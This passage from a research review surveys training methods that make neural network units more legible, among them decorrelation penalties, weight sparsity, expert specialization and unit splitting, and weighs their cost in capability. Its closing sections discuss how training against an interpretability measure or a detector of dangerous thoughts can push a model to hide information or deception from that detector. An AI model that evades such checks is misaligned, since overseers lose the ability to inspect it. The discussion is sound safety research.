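These gains are small. For the largest model tested without examples, 1.9% is about one percentage point of accuracy, and dropout did just as well for the middle-sized model. The models also trained for only a tenth of the usual number of steps, so the penalty may have helped only because training was at an early stage. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that the penalty can produce the sudden improvements they hope for.

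The two results are compatible. One study made the activity for different inputs less alike during preference training, and the other discouraged unusually strong responses in a few layers during pretraining. Either method could improve a model by reducing overfitting or helping the model use its units better. Neither study measured whether people could recognize what the units respond to, so the results provide little evidence about whether legible units help or harm a model.

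### Decorrelating experts

Some models divide their work among subnetworks called experts, and a router sets how much each expert contributes for a given input. If the experts learn much the same thing, labelling them by role is misleading. *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether making experts less alike gives more faithful explanations. The models tested were classifiers that combined several kinds of data, such as a film's poster and plot summary, rather than general language models.

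Each expert was assigned one kind of information, such as information found only in the poster, information shared by the poster and text, or information that emerged only from the two together. Kim and colleagues added one of three penalties to training. The first reduced the cosine similarity between two experts' activity for the same input. The second reduced centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole representations and, like RSA, is unaffected by rotation. The third, modelled on Barlow Twins, reduced correlations between differently numbered units in different experts. This is an odd way to separate experts, because two identical experts would satisfy the penalty perfectly if the units within each expert were uncorrelated with one another.

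An explanation here ranks the parts of an input by how much they contributed to the answer. If the ranking is faithful, removing the top-ranked parts should lower the model's score for its answer much more than removing random parts. The table gives the difference between the two drops, averaged over removals of 5% to 25%.

| Data | No penalty | Cosine | CKA | Barlow-style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
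| App screens | 13.2 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 22.7 |
| Hospital records | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 5.3 |
| Film genres | 20.4 | 27.1 | 24.7 | 24.8 |

Every penalty improved the result on every dataset, and a second test that kept only the top-ranked parts showed the same pattern. Classification scores stayed within about two percentage points of the original models' scores, partly because Kim and colleagues rejected any penalty strength that lowered them by more than that on validation data. From the remaining strengths, they chose the one that gave the most faithful explanations on the same data. The final scores come from separate test data, but the models without a penalty were not tuned through a comparable search. The results also varied a lot between random starting points, especially for CKA on the app screens.

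Decorrelation may not have been enough by itself. On the app screens, a model with neither assigned roles nor the CKA penalty scored 16.5. Adding only the roles lowered this to 13.2, adding only the penalty raised it slightly to 17.5, and adding both raised it to 29.1. In the second test, the penalty alone made explanations less faithful, but the penalty helped on both tests in a more standard mixture-of-experts model without assigned roles.

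Kim and colleagues also used artificial data for which they knew the right expert. Without the penalty, that expert received between 16% and 31% of the routing weight, close to the 25% that an even split among four experts would give. With the penalty, the experts became more specialized, but the right one's share rose only to between 27% and 42%.

This is some of the better evidence that decorrelation can help with explanations. But it concerns large parts of a network whose roles the designers chose in advance, so it doesn't show that decorrelating individual units would make them recognizable. A faithful explanation can also be hard to understand, and no one asked people to use these explanations.

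### Removing most of the weights

Gao and colleagues constrained the connections instead. Spreading a concept over many units is difficult when each unit has only a few incoming and outgoing connections. They trained small transformers, mostly with eight layers, to predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights (by absolute value) in each matrix to zero, leaving every matrix with the same fraction of nonzero weights.

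The models started dense, meaning that any weight could be nonzero, and became steadily sparser over the first half of training. A weight set to zero still received updates, so it could return if it became large enough. The procedure usually left each unit at least four connections, to reduce the number of units that never became active.

To measure legibility, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. One was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another was to remember whether a variable held a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still met a fixed standard of performance. A learned mask selected which units and channels to keep, and they froze the rest at their average activity. The score was the number of connections left in the circuit, averaged over the tasks.

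At any level of task performance, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Freezing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on the task, while freezing only the circuit badly damaged it, so by this test the circuits were both sufficient and necessary.

### Two circuits

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (individual units or channels) and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one unit activates for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and the second to choose the matching closing mark. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which this task uses 9, so it might be possible to find such a circuit without knowing the task beforehand.

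Another circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two nested ones. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the preceding text, and compares the average with a threshold. Longer text dilutes the average, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. With invented numbers, two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. When Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, the full model did make this mistake. They also got it to close two lists when there was only one, by placing unmatched brackets in an earlier comment.

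The long-list failure also occurred in dense models of similar ability. Few other studies in this field have predicted a specific, previously unknown error from a network's internals. Such a prediction is better evidence of understanding the network than a small circuit alone.

But the team examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be difficult to trace without data from the task. For more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other things. Only some nodes in the string circuit kept the same meaning across all the training text.

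### The trade-off and the effect of width

Making a model of a given size sparser produced smaller circuits but a higher loss. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed reduced both circuit size and loss. In a made-up example, a model with 10,000 nonzero weights has an average of 100 per unit if it has 100 units, but only 10 per unit if it has 1,000. The wider model has no more connections to trace, but they can be arranged in more ways, and there is less need for one unit to serve several functions.

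A larger model can therefore be both more capable and more legible than a smaller one, but this has worked only up to a point. Gao and colleagues had difficulty preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge. Training on more text lowered the loss but didn't solve the problem, because it generally made the circuits larger.

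Sparse models trained this way also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits for dense multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip can do only about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they don't expect this kind of sparsity ever to match dense models in efficiency.

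Circuit size is also only one measure of legibility. Another is how well a circuit works when each node is treated as simply on or off, because an observer then has to explain only when a node is on, not how strongly. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing the activity of every node in a circuit with one of two values and measuring how much performance on the task fell. It generally fell more in models with fewer nonzero weights. A sparser model may therefore have fewer connections to trace but carry more information in the strength of each signal.

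### Bridges to dense models

Since nobody is likely to build the most capable models this way, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside bridges, one before each attention or MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse.

Training rewards accurate translation between the two models in both directions. It also rewards hybrids, which start in one model and cross a bridge into the other partway through, for making the same predictions as the dense model. This pushes the two models to do similar things at similar depths, because otherwise the second half of a hybrid could not use the first half's output.

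Gao and colleagues tested the bridges on a dense model with four layers. They found a channel in the sparse model that distinguished single from double quotation marks, changed its value, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to produce the other kind of mark. In a second test, they altered a channel that tracked whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's prediction shifted in the expected direction, but the effect was weaker.

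Two successful edits in a very small model are a promising start. They show that a readable channel in the sparse model corresponds to a direction that affects the dense model's behaviour, but the dense model could use that direction in a different circuit.

### Reading single weights

A circuit describes what some connections do for one task, but a connection could do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has one explanation across all of a model's training text. They studied only nonzero weights in MLP layers.

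They set each weight to zero in turn and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read the passages containing those tokens and wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when that weight matters, each as a short piece of code. For example, one rule might pick out verbs of speech such as "called" and "shouted".

To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves the loss 2 units above normal, that recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves the loss 9 units above normal, that recovers 10%. For a rule to count as good, the first test must recover at least 75% of the effect and the second at most 25%. The rule must also apply to at most half of all tokens, because otherwise a rule that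 always applied could pass.

| Model | Weights with a good rule, on the text used to write it | Weights whose rule held up reliably on new text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, dense, general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Between them, sparsity raised the share from 1.5% to 9.6%. The large drop on new text, especially for the dense models, also shows that a language model can easily write a convincing rule for something that has no simple explanation.

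This supports the circuit results with a different method and without choosing tasks in advance. Still, only about 15% of the nonzero weights in the best model had a reliable rule, and roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects did. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, so a reader might still not know what it contributes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim didn't test whether people found the rules useful.

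### Comparing the three kinds of pressure

Gao and colleagues varied weight sparsity and activation sparsity separately in their weight-sparse models, which allows a direct comparison of the two pressures. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between capability and circuit size, but too much made it worse. With sparser weights, more units could be active at once without becoming polysemantic, so the two pressures seem to complement each other.

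Attention can also be made sparse. It usually spreads a little weight over many tokens. Barez and colleagues fine-tuned an existing language model until each attention head, one of the parallel parts of an attention layer, put weight on only a few tokens. Performance stayed close to the original model's, and diagrams of how features influence one another became simpler. This takes much less compute than training a weight-sparse model from scratch, but it leaves the MLP units as they were.

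The other comparisons are indirect, since each study used its own models and its own idea of legibility.

| What training changed | What became easier to read | Who or what judged it | Capability or cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition between units (softmax linear units) | The strongest responses of more units | People | Almost no loss, but only with a step that may hide other features |
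| Similarity between inputs (preference training) | Not established | Nobody rated the units | Better scores on all nine tests |
| Similarity between experts | Which parts of an input mattered | Automatic tests | Within about two percentage points |
| Number of nonzero weights | Circuits for simple tasks, and some single weights | Automatic tests, plus three circuits read by researchers | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power |

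Decorrelation had few downsides and sometimes improved performance, but it has the weakest evidence that people can read the resulting units. Weight sparsity has the strongest evidence and by far the largest downsides. This difference in legibility is roughly what the mathematics of rotation predicts. Rotating a layer's units leaves the penalty in preference training unchanged, but it normally makes sparse weights dense and changes the output of the softmax function. Only weight sparsity and softmax therefore directly favor aligning a network's features with its units.

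## Whether legibility costs capability or adds to it

Premise 4 of the hopeful argument was that the pressure to decorrelate or sparsify reduces capability only a little. Results from the language models just described conflict on this. Weight-sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones, while adding a decorrelation term to preference training raised scores. The results differ partly because the methods differ, and partly because researchers hold different things equal when they compare a legible network with an ordinary one.

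### Equal size, equal compute and equal loss

Researchers can compare a legible network with an ordinary one at equal size (the same number of weights), equal compute (the same number of operations in training) or equal loss. At equal size or equal compute, the interpretability tax is the legible network's additional loss. At equal loss, it is the extra compute needed to train the legible network until it predicts as well as the ordinary one.

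Suppose (with invented numbers) that a legible network and an ordinary one have the same number of weights and train for the same number of steps. The legible network ends with 2% lower loss, but each of its steps takes three times as much computation. Suppose also that each network's loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the compute spent on training it.

| Held equal | Result for the legible network |
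| --- | --- |
| Number of weights and training steps | loss 2% lower |
| Training compute | loss 3.5% higher |
| Loss | twice the training compute |

The network's designers could truthfully report a gain in capability even though the computing bill would double. Loss also falls so slowly as compute increases that a developer would need about 2.7 times the compute to bring down a loss that is 5% too high.

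The answer also depends on how size is measured. Widening a weight-sparse model while keeping its number of nonzero weights fixed lowered the loss, but this is a gain at equal size only if zero weights aren't counted. Softmax linear units matched ordinary models at nearly equal size, but only with a normalization step that may have hidden features from view. If the model didn't become more legible, its matching performance is little evidence that legibility can be gained without losing capability.

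### Why superposition suggests a tax

The main argument for a tax starts from the superposition hypothesis. Nothing in ordinary training stops a network from giving each feature its own unit. If training packs several features into each unit instead, the packing presumably lowers the loss, so forbidding it at a fixed size should raise the loss. If Θ is the set of all possible weights, and S is the subset for which no unit mixes features, then

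min over S of L ≥ min over Θ of L

because searching a smaller set can't turn up a lower minimum. More units would not remove the cost, on this argument, because there is no natural limit to the number of useful concepts. A model with spare units can divide dogs into breeds and breeds into poses, and each division lowers the loss a little.

A toy experiment supports the idea that packing more features than units into a network helps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, compressed 40 artificial features into 20 units and trained a classifier to identify the largest feature. The classifier was right 58% of the time with superposition and 50% of the time when each unit kept one feature and the network dropped the rest. However, each feature was present 80% of the time, and Elhage and colleagues found that networks mainly use superposition when features are rare.

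The inequality holds for the lowest loss that any setting of the weights could reach. Training stops short of that minimum, so a constraint could lead to a better solution than training would otherwise find. The inequality also doesn't cover loss on new data, which a constraint can reduce by preventing overfitting. And the argument depends on the assumption that a network with superposition can't be legible, although researchers may be able to separate the features after training.

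Sparsity can help with both capability and legibility. A sparse code filters out noise and is simpler for later layers to learn from. But another argument for a tradeoff between the two is that the level of sparsity that works best for the network is unlikely to be the level that people find easiest to read.

This is a good reason to expect some tax, but not necessarily a large one. Near a smooth peak, small movements cost very little. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a network's accuracy depends on the share s of its units that are silent:

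accuracy = 80 − 200(s − 0.8)²

Raising s from 0.8 to 0.85 lowers performance by only half a percentage point, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.95, three times as far, lowers performance by 4.5 points. If people find the network easier to read as s rises, the first gains in legibility reduce capability very little and the later ones reduce it much more.

### Whether brains are a counterexample

People who argue that legibility need not reduce capability often cite brains as evidence. Brains did not evolve to be legible, yet researchers learned to influence them with crude tools. In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats found electric current through certain brain regions rewarding, and a decade later Robert Heath reported similar results in people. If evolution produced a capable and fairly legible design by accident, engineers who aim for legibility should be able to do better.

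One reply is that brains work under constraints that artificial networks don't share. A brain has to keep working after a blow to the head, which requires redundancy, and that redundancy may be why an electrode placed roughly in the right area has an effect. Training might push an artificial network towards something more like the shortest program for a task, and such programs are notoriously hard to follow. Defenders of the analogy answer that artificial networks also face disruption during training, for example from dropout, and that a network whose parts all keep changing has to be less brittle than a very short program.

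A more basic weakness of the analogy is that it uses "readable" broadly. Finding a place where electrical current rewards a rat lets us influence its behaviour but doesn't tell us what individual neurons respond to. By that narrower standard, the prefrontal neurons with mixed selectivity are not especially readable. A brain region may also match a human concept such as reward only approximately, and the difference could matter a great deal to someone relying on such a match to keep an AI system safe.

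The same line of thought led to a proposal close to the subject here: measure the correlations between a network's units and add a training term that makes most of them close to zero, in the hope of small circuits with few connections between them. The proposal came with a caveat, that the units might develop more complicated relations that the term doesn't penalize. This can easily happen. Let x and y be two separate coin tosses, each scored −1 or 1, and let a third unit be their product:

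z = xy

Any two of the three units are statistically independent, so all pairwise correlations are zero. But any two units determine the third exactly, so a penalty on pairs can't detect that one unit is redundant.

Sceptics also object that networks with polysemantic units may perform better. If so, developers who discourage such units are at a disadvantage, and it would be safer to find ways of separating the features these units mix than to forbid the units. There is now some evidence for and against this objection.

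### A bonus when labels are wrong

Zhang and colleagues looked for situations in which monosemantic features improve performance. They trained an image network, ResNet-18, with an ordinary contrastive method and compared its units with the entries of an SAE trained on that network and with the units of a network trained with the non-negative method described earlier. They then replaced a share of the training labels with random wrong ones and trained a simple classifier on each frozen representation. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images from a 100-category version of ImageNet.

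| Share of training labels that were wrong | Ordinary units | SAE entries | Non-negative units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 66.8 | 66.1 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 63.3 | 65.2 | 65.5 |
| 30% | 60.1 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| 60% | 54.9 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| 90% | 34.5 | 45.7 | 48.1 |

The non-negative units lost between zero and 0.7 points with correct labels and gained 13.6 points (13.7 in the paper's text) with 90% wrong labels. Learning is still possible at that level because the errors are spread over 99 categories, so the right label is about 11 times as common as any particular wrong one. On CIFAR-100, a collection of smaller images, the non-negative units lost 1.8 points with correct labels and gained 9.6 with 90% wrong.

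The gains for other kinds of difficulty were smaller. The non-negative units gained about two points when the test images were sketches, had altered textures or were corrupted. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the whole network on a tenth of the labelled images, keeping the units non-negative raised accuracy on new images from 49.2% to 52.9% but lowered it on the training images. With all the labelled images, the gain was only half a point.

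These results look like protection against overfitting, which helps most when data are scarce or unreliable. Passi and colleagues' unlabelled training also gave a classifier an early advantage that shrank as labelled images became plentiful. The benefit is real, but it may be smaller for developers with large, clean datasets.

The word "monosemantic" also overstates the result. For each unit, Zhang and colleagues measured what share of the images that activated it belonged to the most common category among them. The score was 1.0% in the network without constraints, about what chance would produce with 100 categories. It rose to 7.2% for the SAE entries and 12.3% for the non-negative units, a large improvement but still far from one category per unit. Units that score well also help with the task, because a unit that tracks a category makes that category easier to learn from a few correct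 labels. The researchers did not ask people to interpret the units, and neither method used decorrelation.

The theoretical explanation is partly convincing. It compares a pure unit, x₁, with a mixed unit, x₁ − x₂, using a measure of how well a unit separates two classes:

J = Δμ / (σ₀σ₁)

where Δμ is the distance between the class averages and σ₀ and σ₁ describe the spread within each class. Zhang and colleagues proved that the mixed unit has the higher J when labels are correct, that wrong labels reduce its J by a larger proportion, and that the pure unit is at least as good once a quarter of the labels are wrong. The trouble is that doubling all of a unit's values doubles Δμ but quadruples σ₀σ₁, so J halves although the unit carries the same information. The result about proportions survives such rescaling, but the crossover at a quarter does not.

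One experiment compared ordinary LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small number of parameters, with a sparse version. Llama 2 fine-tuned to classify film reviews was more accurate with the sparse version (94.8% against 92.8%) and had a lower average harmfulness score (3.5 against 7.9). On a second task, following general instructions, the harmfulness scores were almost the same (6.0 against 6.1). The experiment's only evidence of monosemanticity was the share of activations that were zero.

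### Faster training from decorrelated inputs

Decorrelation can also speed up learning. When two inputs to a layer usually rise and fall together, it is hard to tell which one is responsible for a good prediction.

The earlier example of two cells with a correlation of 0.8 shows the size of the effect. For a single linear unit trained on squared error, the curvature of the loss is the covariance matrix of the inputs, so it is 1.8 along the sum of the two signals and 0.2 along their difference. With a step size of 1/1.8, gradient descent removes the error along the sum in one step, but each step removes only a ninth of the remaining error along the difference, so reducing that error to 1% of its original size takes about 39 steps. With white inputs, a single step of size 1 removes both errors.

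Dalm, Offergeld and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Deep Learning with Decorrelated Backpropagation*, applied this idea throughout an 18-layer image network. They multiplied each layer's input z by a matrix R to get x = Rz, and adjusted R after each training step to bring the products of different entries of x closer to zero. A second version also pushed each entry's variance towards 1, which amounts to whitening. The table compares whitening with ordinary training on ImageNet.

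| | Ordinary training | With whitened inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best accuracy on test images | 54.1% | 55.2% |
| Time to reach its own best accuracy | 3.7 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Time to reach 54.1% | 3.7 hours | 1.5 hours |

Whitening did slightly better than decorrelation alone. The comparison is fair in that Dalm and colleagues tuned the learning rates for both methods and averaged over three random starting points. But they trained for only 50 passes through the data and skipped the random cropping and flipping that researchers usually use. ResNet-18 normally reaches about 70% accuracy, so it isn't clear how much of the advantage would remain in a better-trained network.

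The saving also depends on an efficient implementation. *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) estimates that for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, straightforward decorrelation raises the work per training step from 6 billion operations to 14 billion. Decorrelation would then have to cut the number of steps by 57% to keep total compute the same. Dalm and colleagues reduced the extra time to 13% per pass, partly by estimating the correlations from a tenth of each batch.

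Faster learning is a benefit of decorrelation, but not yet evidence of a benefit from legibility, which Dalm and colleagues didn't measure. The decorrelated list x exists only between layers, and after training they fold R into the layer's weights. The units someone would inspect are the layer's outputs, which can still be correlated. The faster learning also doesn't favour readable axes, because plain gradient descent learns equally fast from any rotation of the same white inputs.

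### A decorrelation term and delayed generalization

Small networks sometimes memorize their training examples long before they do well on new ones, a delay that researchers call grokking. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Leon (2026) tested whether seven mechanisms borrowed from neuroscience could shorten this delay. One penalized the squared correlations between units. Another, homeostasis, made activations sparse by adjusting each unit's threshold until the unit was active for about 12% of inputs. A third made weights sparse by keeping only the largest 35% of the weights into the hidden layer.

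In one task, the input was a list of 40 values, each −1 or 1, and the answer was the product of the first three. Leon trained networks with 1,000 hidden units and ran each combination of mechanisms 20 times.

| Mechanisms switched on | Passes through the data until perfect test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 137 |
| Homeostasis | 69 |
| Weight sparsity | 43 |
| Homeostasis and weight sparsity | 22 |
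| All seven | 18 |
| All except decorrelation and competition between units | 17 |

The two kinds of sparsity account for nearly all of the improvement, and the fastest combination left out decorrelation. The other task was to classify points from four noisy clusters when 5% of the training labels were wrong. With all connections in place, decorrelation alone never reached 90% test accuracy, while homeostasis alone eventually reached 100%. The decorrelation penalty also requires a lot of computation in wide networks, because the number of correlations grows with the square of the number of units.

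On the cluster task, weight sparsity made success possible without homeostasis, but with homeostasis it delayed perfect accuracy in 16 of 17 comparisons. The product task suits sparse connections unusually well because 37 of its 40 inputs are irrelevant. The result counts against the idea that decorrelation reliably helps a network find the general rule. It doesn't rule out a benefit elsewhere, because the networks for both tasks had one hidden layer and the decorrelation penalty had one fixed strength.

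### Splitting units without changing predictions

If polysemantic units do perform better, researchers can leave them in place during training and split them afterwards. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) took a channel in an image classifier that responded to both digital clocks and cauliflowers and split it into one channel for each. That method needed labels, but a later one, *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), first called ELUDe, works without them.

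They start by collecting the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. For each input, they multiply the activity of every unit in the previous layer by its connecting weight, which shows where the activation came from. Inputs whose activations have similar sources form a cluster, and each cluster gets its own subunit. A weight that matters mainly to one cluster goes to that cluster's subunit, and the subunits share the remaining weights equally.

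Suppose (with invented numbers) that a unit has incoming weights of 3, 2 and 1, from a source active for clocks, a source active for cauliflowers, and one active for both. The new weights would be

clock subunit: 3, 0, 0.5

cauliflower subunit: 0, 2, 0.5

The two subunits' weights add up to the original unit's weights, so for any input their outputs add up to what the original unit computed before its nonlinear step. The rest of the network therefore receives the same signal as before.

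Bağcı and colleagues compared the method with others on the vision transformer DINOv2. In the table, coherence measures how similar a unit's most activating images are, and the label score measures how well a single concept predicts the unit's activity across all the images.

| Method | Coherence | Label score | Classification accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
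| JumpReLU SAE | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |
| Matching pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

The SAEs with more coherent entries lost accuracy, while DUNE had the best scores and lost none. Dividing the weights at random would also preserve accuracy, so the evidence that DUNE's split is meaningful comes from the other two scores, which are automatic. When three AI models judged the units instead, DUNE came second to an older factorization method that had lowered accuracy to 78.3%.

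Splitting units into subunits does not worsen the network's predictions, but it gives readers up to eight times as many units to examine. Subunits from different units may represent the same concept, and removing the duplicates would change the network's behaviour. Most subunits are also active to some degree for any input, and some activations are negative. If one subunit is at 5 and its partner at −5, both look important although together they contribute nothing. The method therefore weakens the claim that legibility must reduce accuracy, but it does not show that people can understand the whole network.

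### When sparsity goes too far

Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) report in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* that extreme sparsity destroys readable features. They combined a variational autoencoder with a sparse autoencoder of 8,192 entries and, during training, cut the number active for each image from 500 to 50. The images were simple computer-generated shapes that varied in five or six known ways.

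As activity became sparser, the share of dead entries, which respond to nothing, rose from 1.2% to 34.4% on the simpler images and from 4.8% to 62.7% on the more varied ones. An ordinary penalty on activity left even more entries dead, up to 90.6%. Training for 100 more passes revived few or none. On the more varied images, the number of entries that closely tracked one property, such as the colour of the floor, fell from 905 to 328.

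Roy and colleagues' results support a more modest conclusion than the catastrophic collapse of interpretability they describe. The images vary in only six properties, so the 328 remaining specialized entries average about 55 per property. The rebuilding error and a measure of how well the network separated the properties both barely changed. For the simpler images, the paper gives two conflicting counts of specialized entries at the same level of sparsity, so it is unclear whether the number fell at all. Nobody examined what the surviving entries responded to.

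Dead units don't necessarily reduce a network's capability, either. In Leon's fastest networks for the product task, about 70% of the hidden units were dead, and around seven units were enough to reproduce the whole network's answers. Leon takes the dead units as a sign that the network had found a compact solution, which is easier to read than one spread over 1,000 units. We can't tell from the number of dead units whether a network has discarded useful features or unnecessary ones.

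### When training rewards the measure itself

A tax can look low because training has satisfied the measure of legibility without making the network legible. If a developer adds a measure T to the training loss,

total = L + λT

then training favours whichever change lowers the total most. Suppose that giving two features separate units would lower λT by 1 but raise L by 0.6, while moving their overlap into a form that T doesn't detect would lower λT by 1 and raise L by only 0.1. Training would favour the second change, and the developer would see a more legible network at a very low cost.

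Writers on AI safety worry most about this when the measure is a detector of dangerous thoughts. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". Byrnes agrees that training a language model this way is almost certainly a bad idea, but he thinks a more brainlike design could avoid the most direct form of the problem. In his proposal, one part of the system stores beliefs and another stores desires. The detector reads the beliefs, but its output changes only the desires, so no training signal pushes the beliefs into a form that the detector misses. Byrnes concedes that rewards could still reinforce an undetected way to deceive if the system happened to find one.

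Decorrelation and sparsity penalties carry less of this risk, because they don't single out content that a model would benefit from concealing. But they still reward a network for moving information to places they don't cover. Softmax linear units may have pushed some information into faint activity, and weight-sparse circuits seem to have moved some from their connections into the strength of their signals.

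One safeguard is to judge legibility with measures not used in training, including tests of what changing a feature does. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) found that features that each responded to only one concept often affected many concepts when altered, even in idealized settings. A low correlation between a feature and other concepts is therefore not enough to show that the feature can be changed without affecting anything else.
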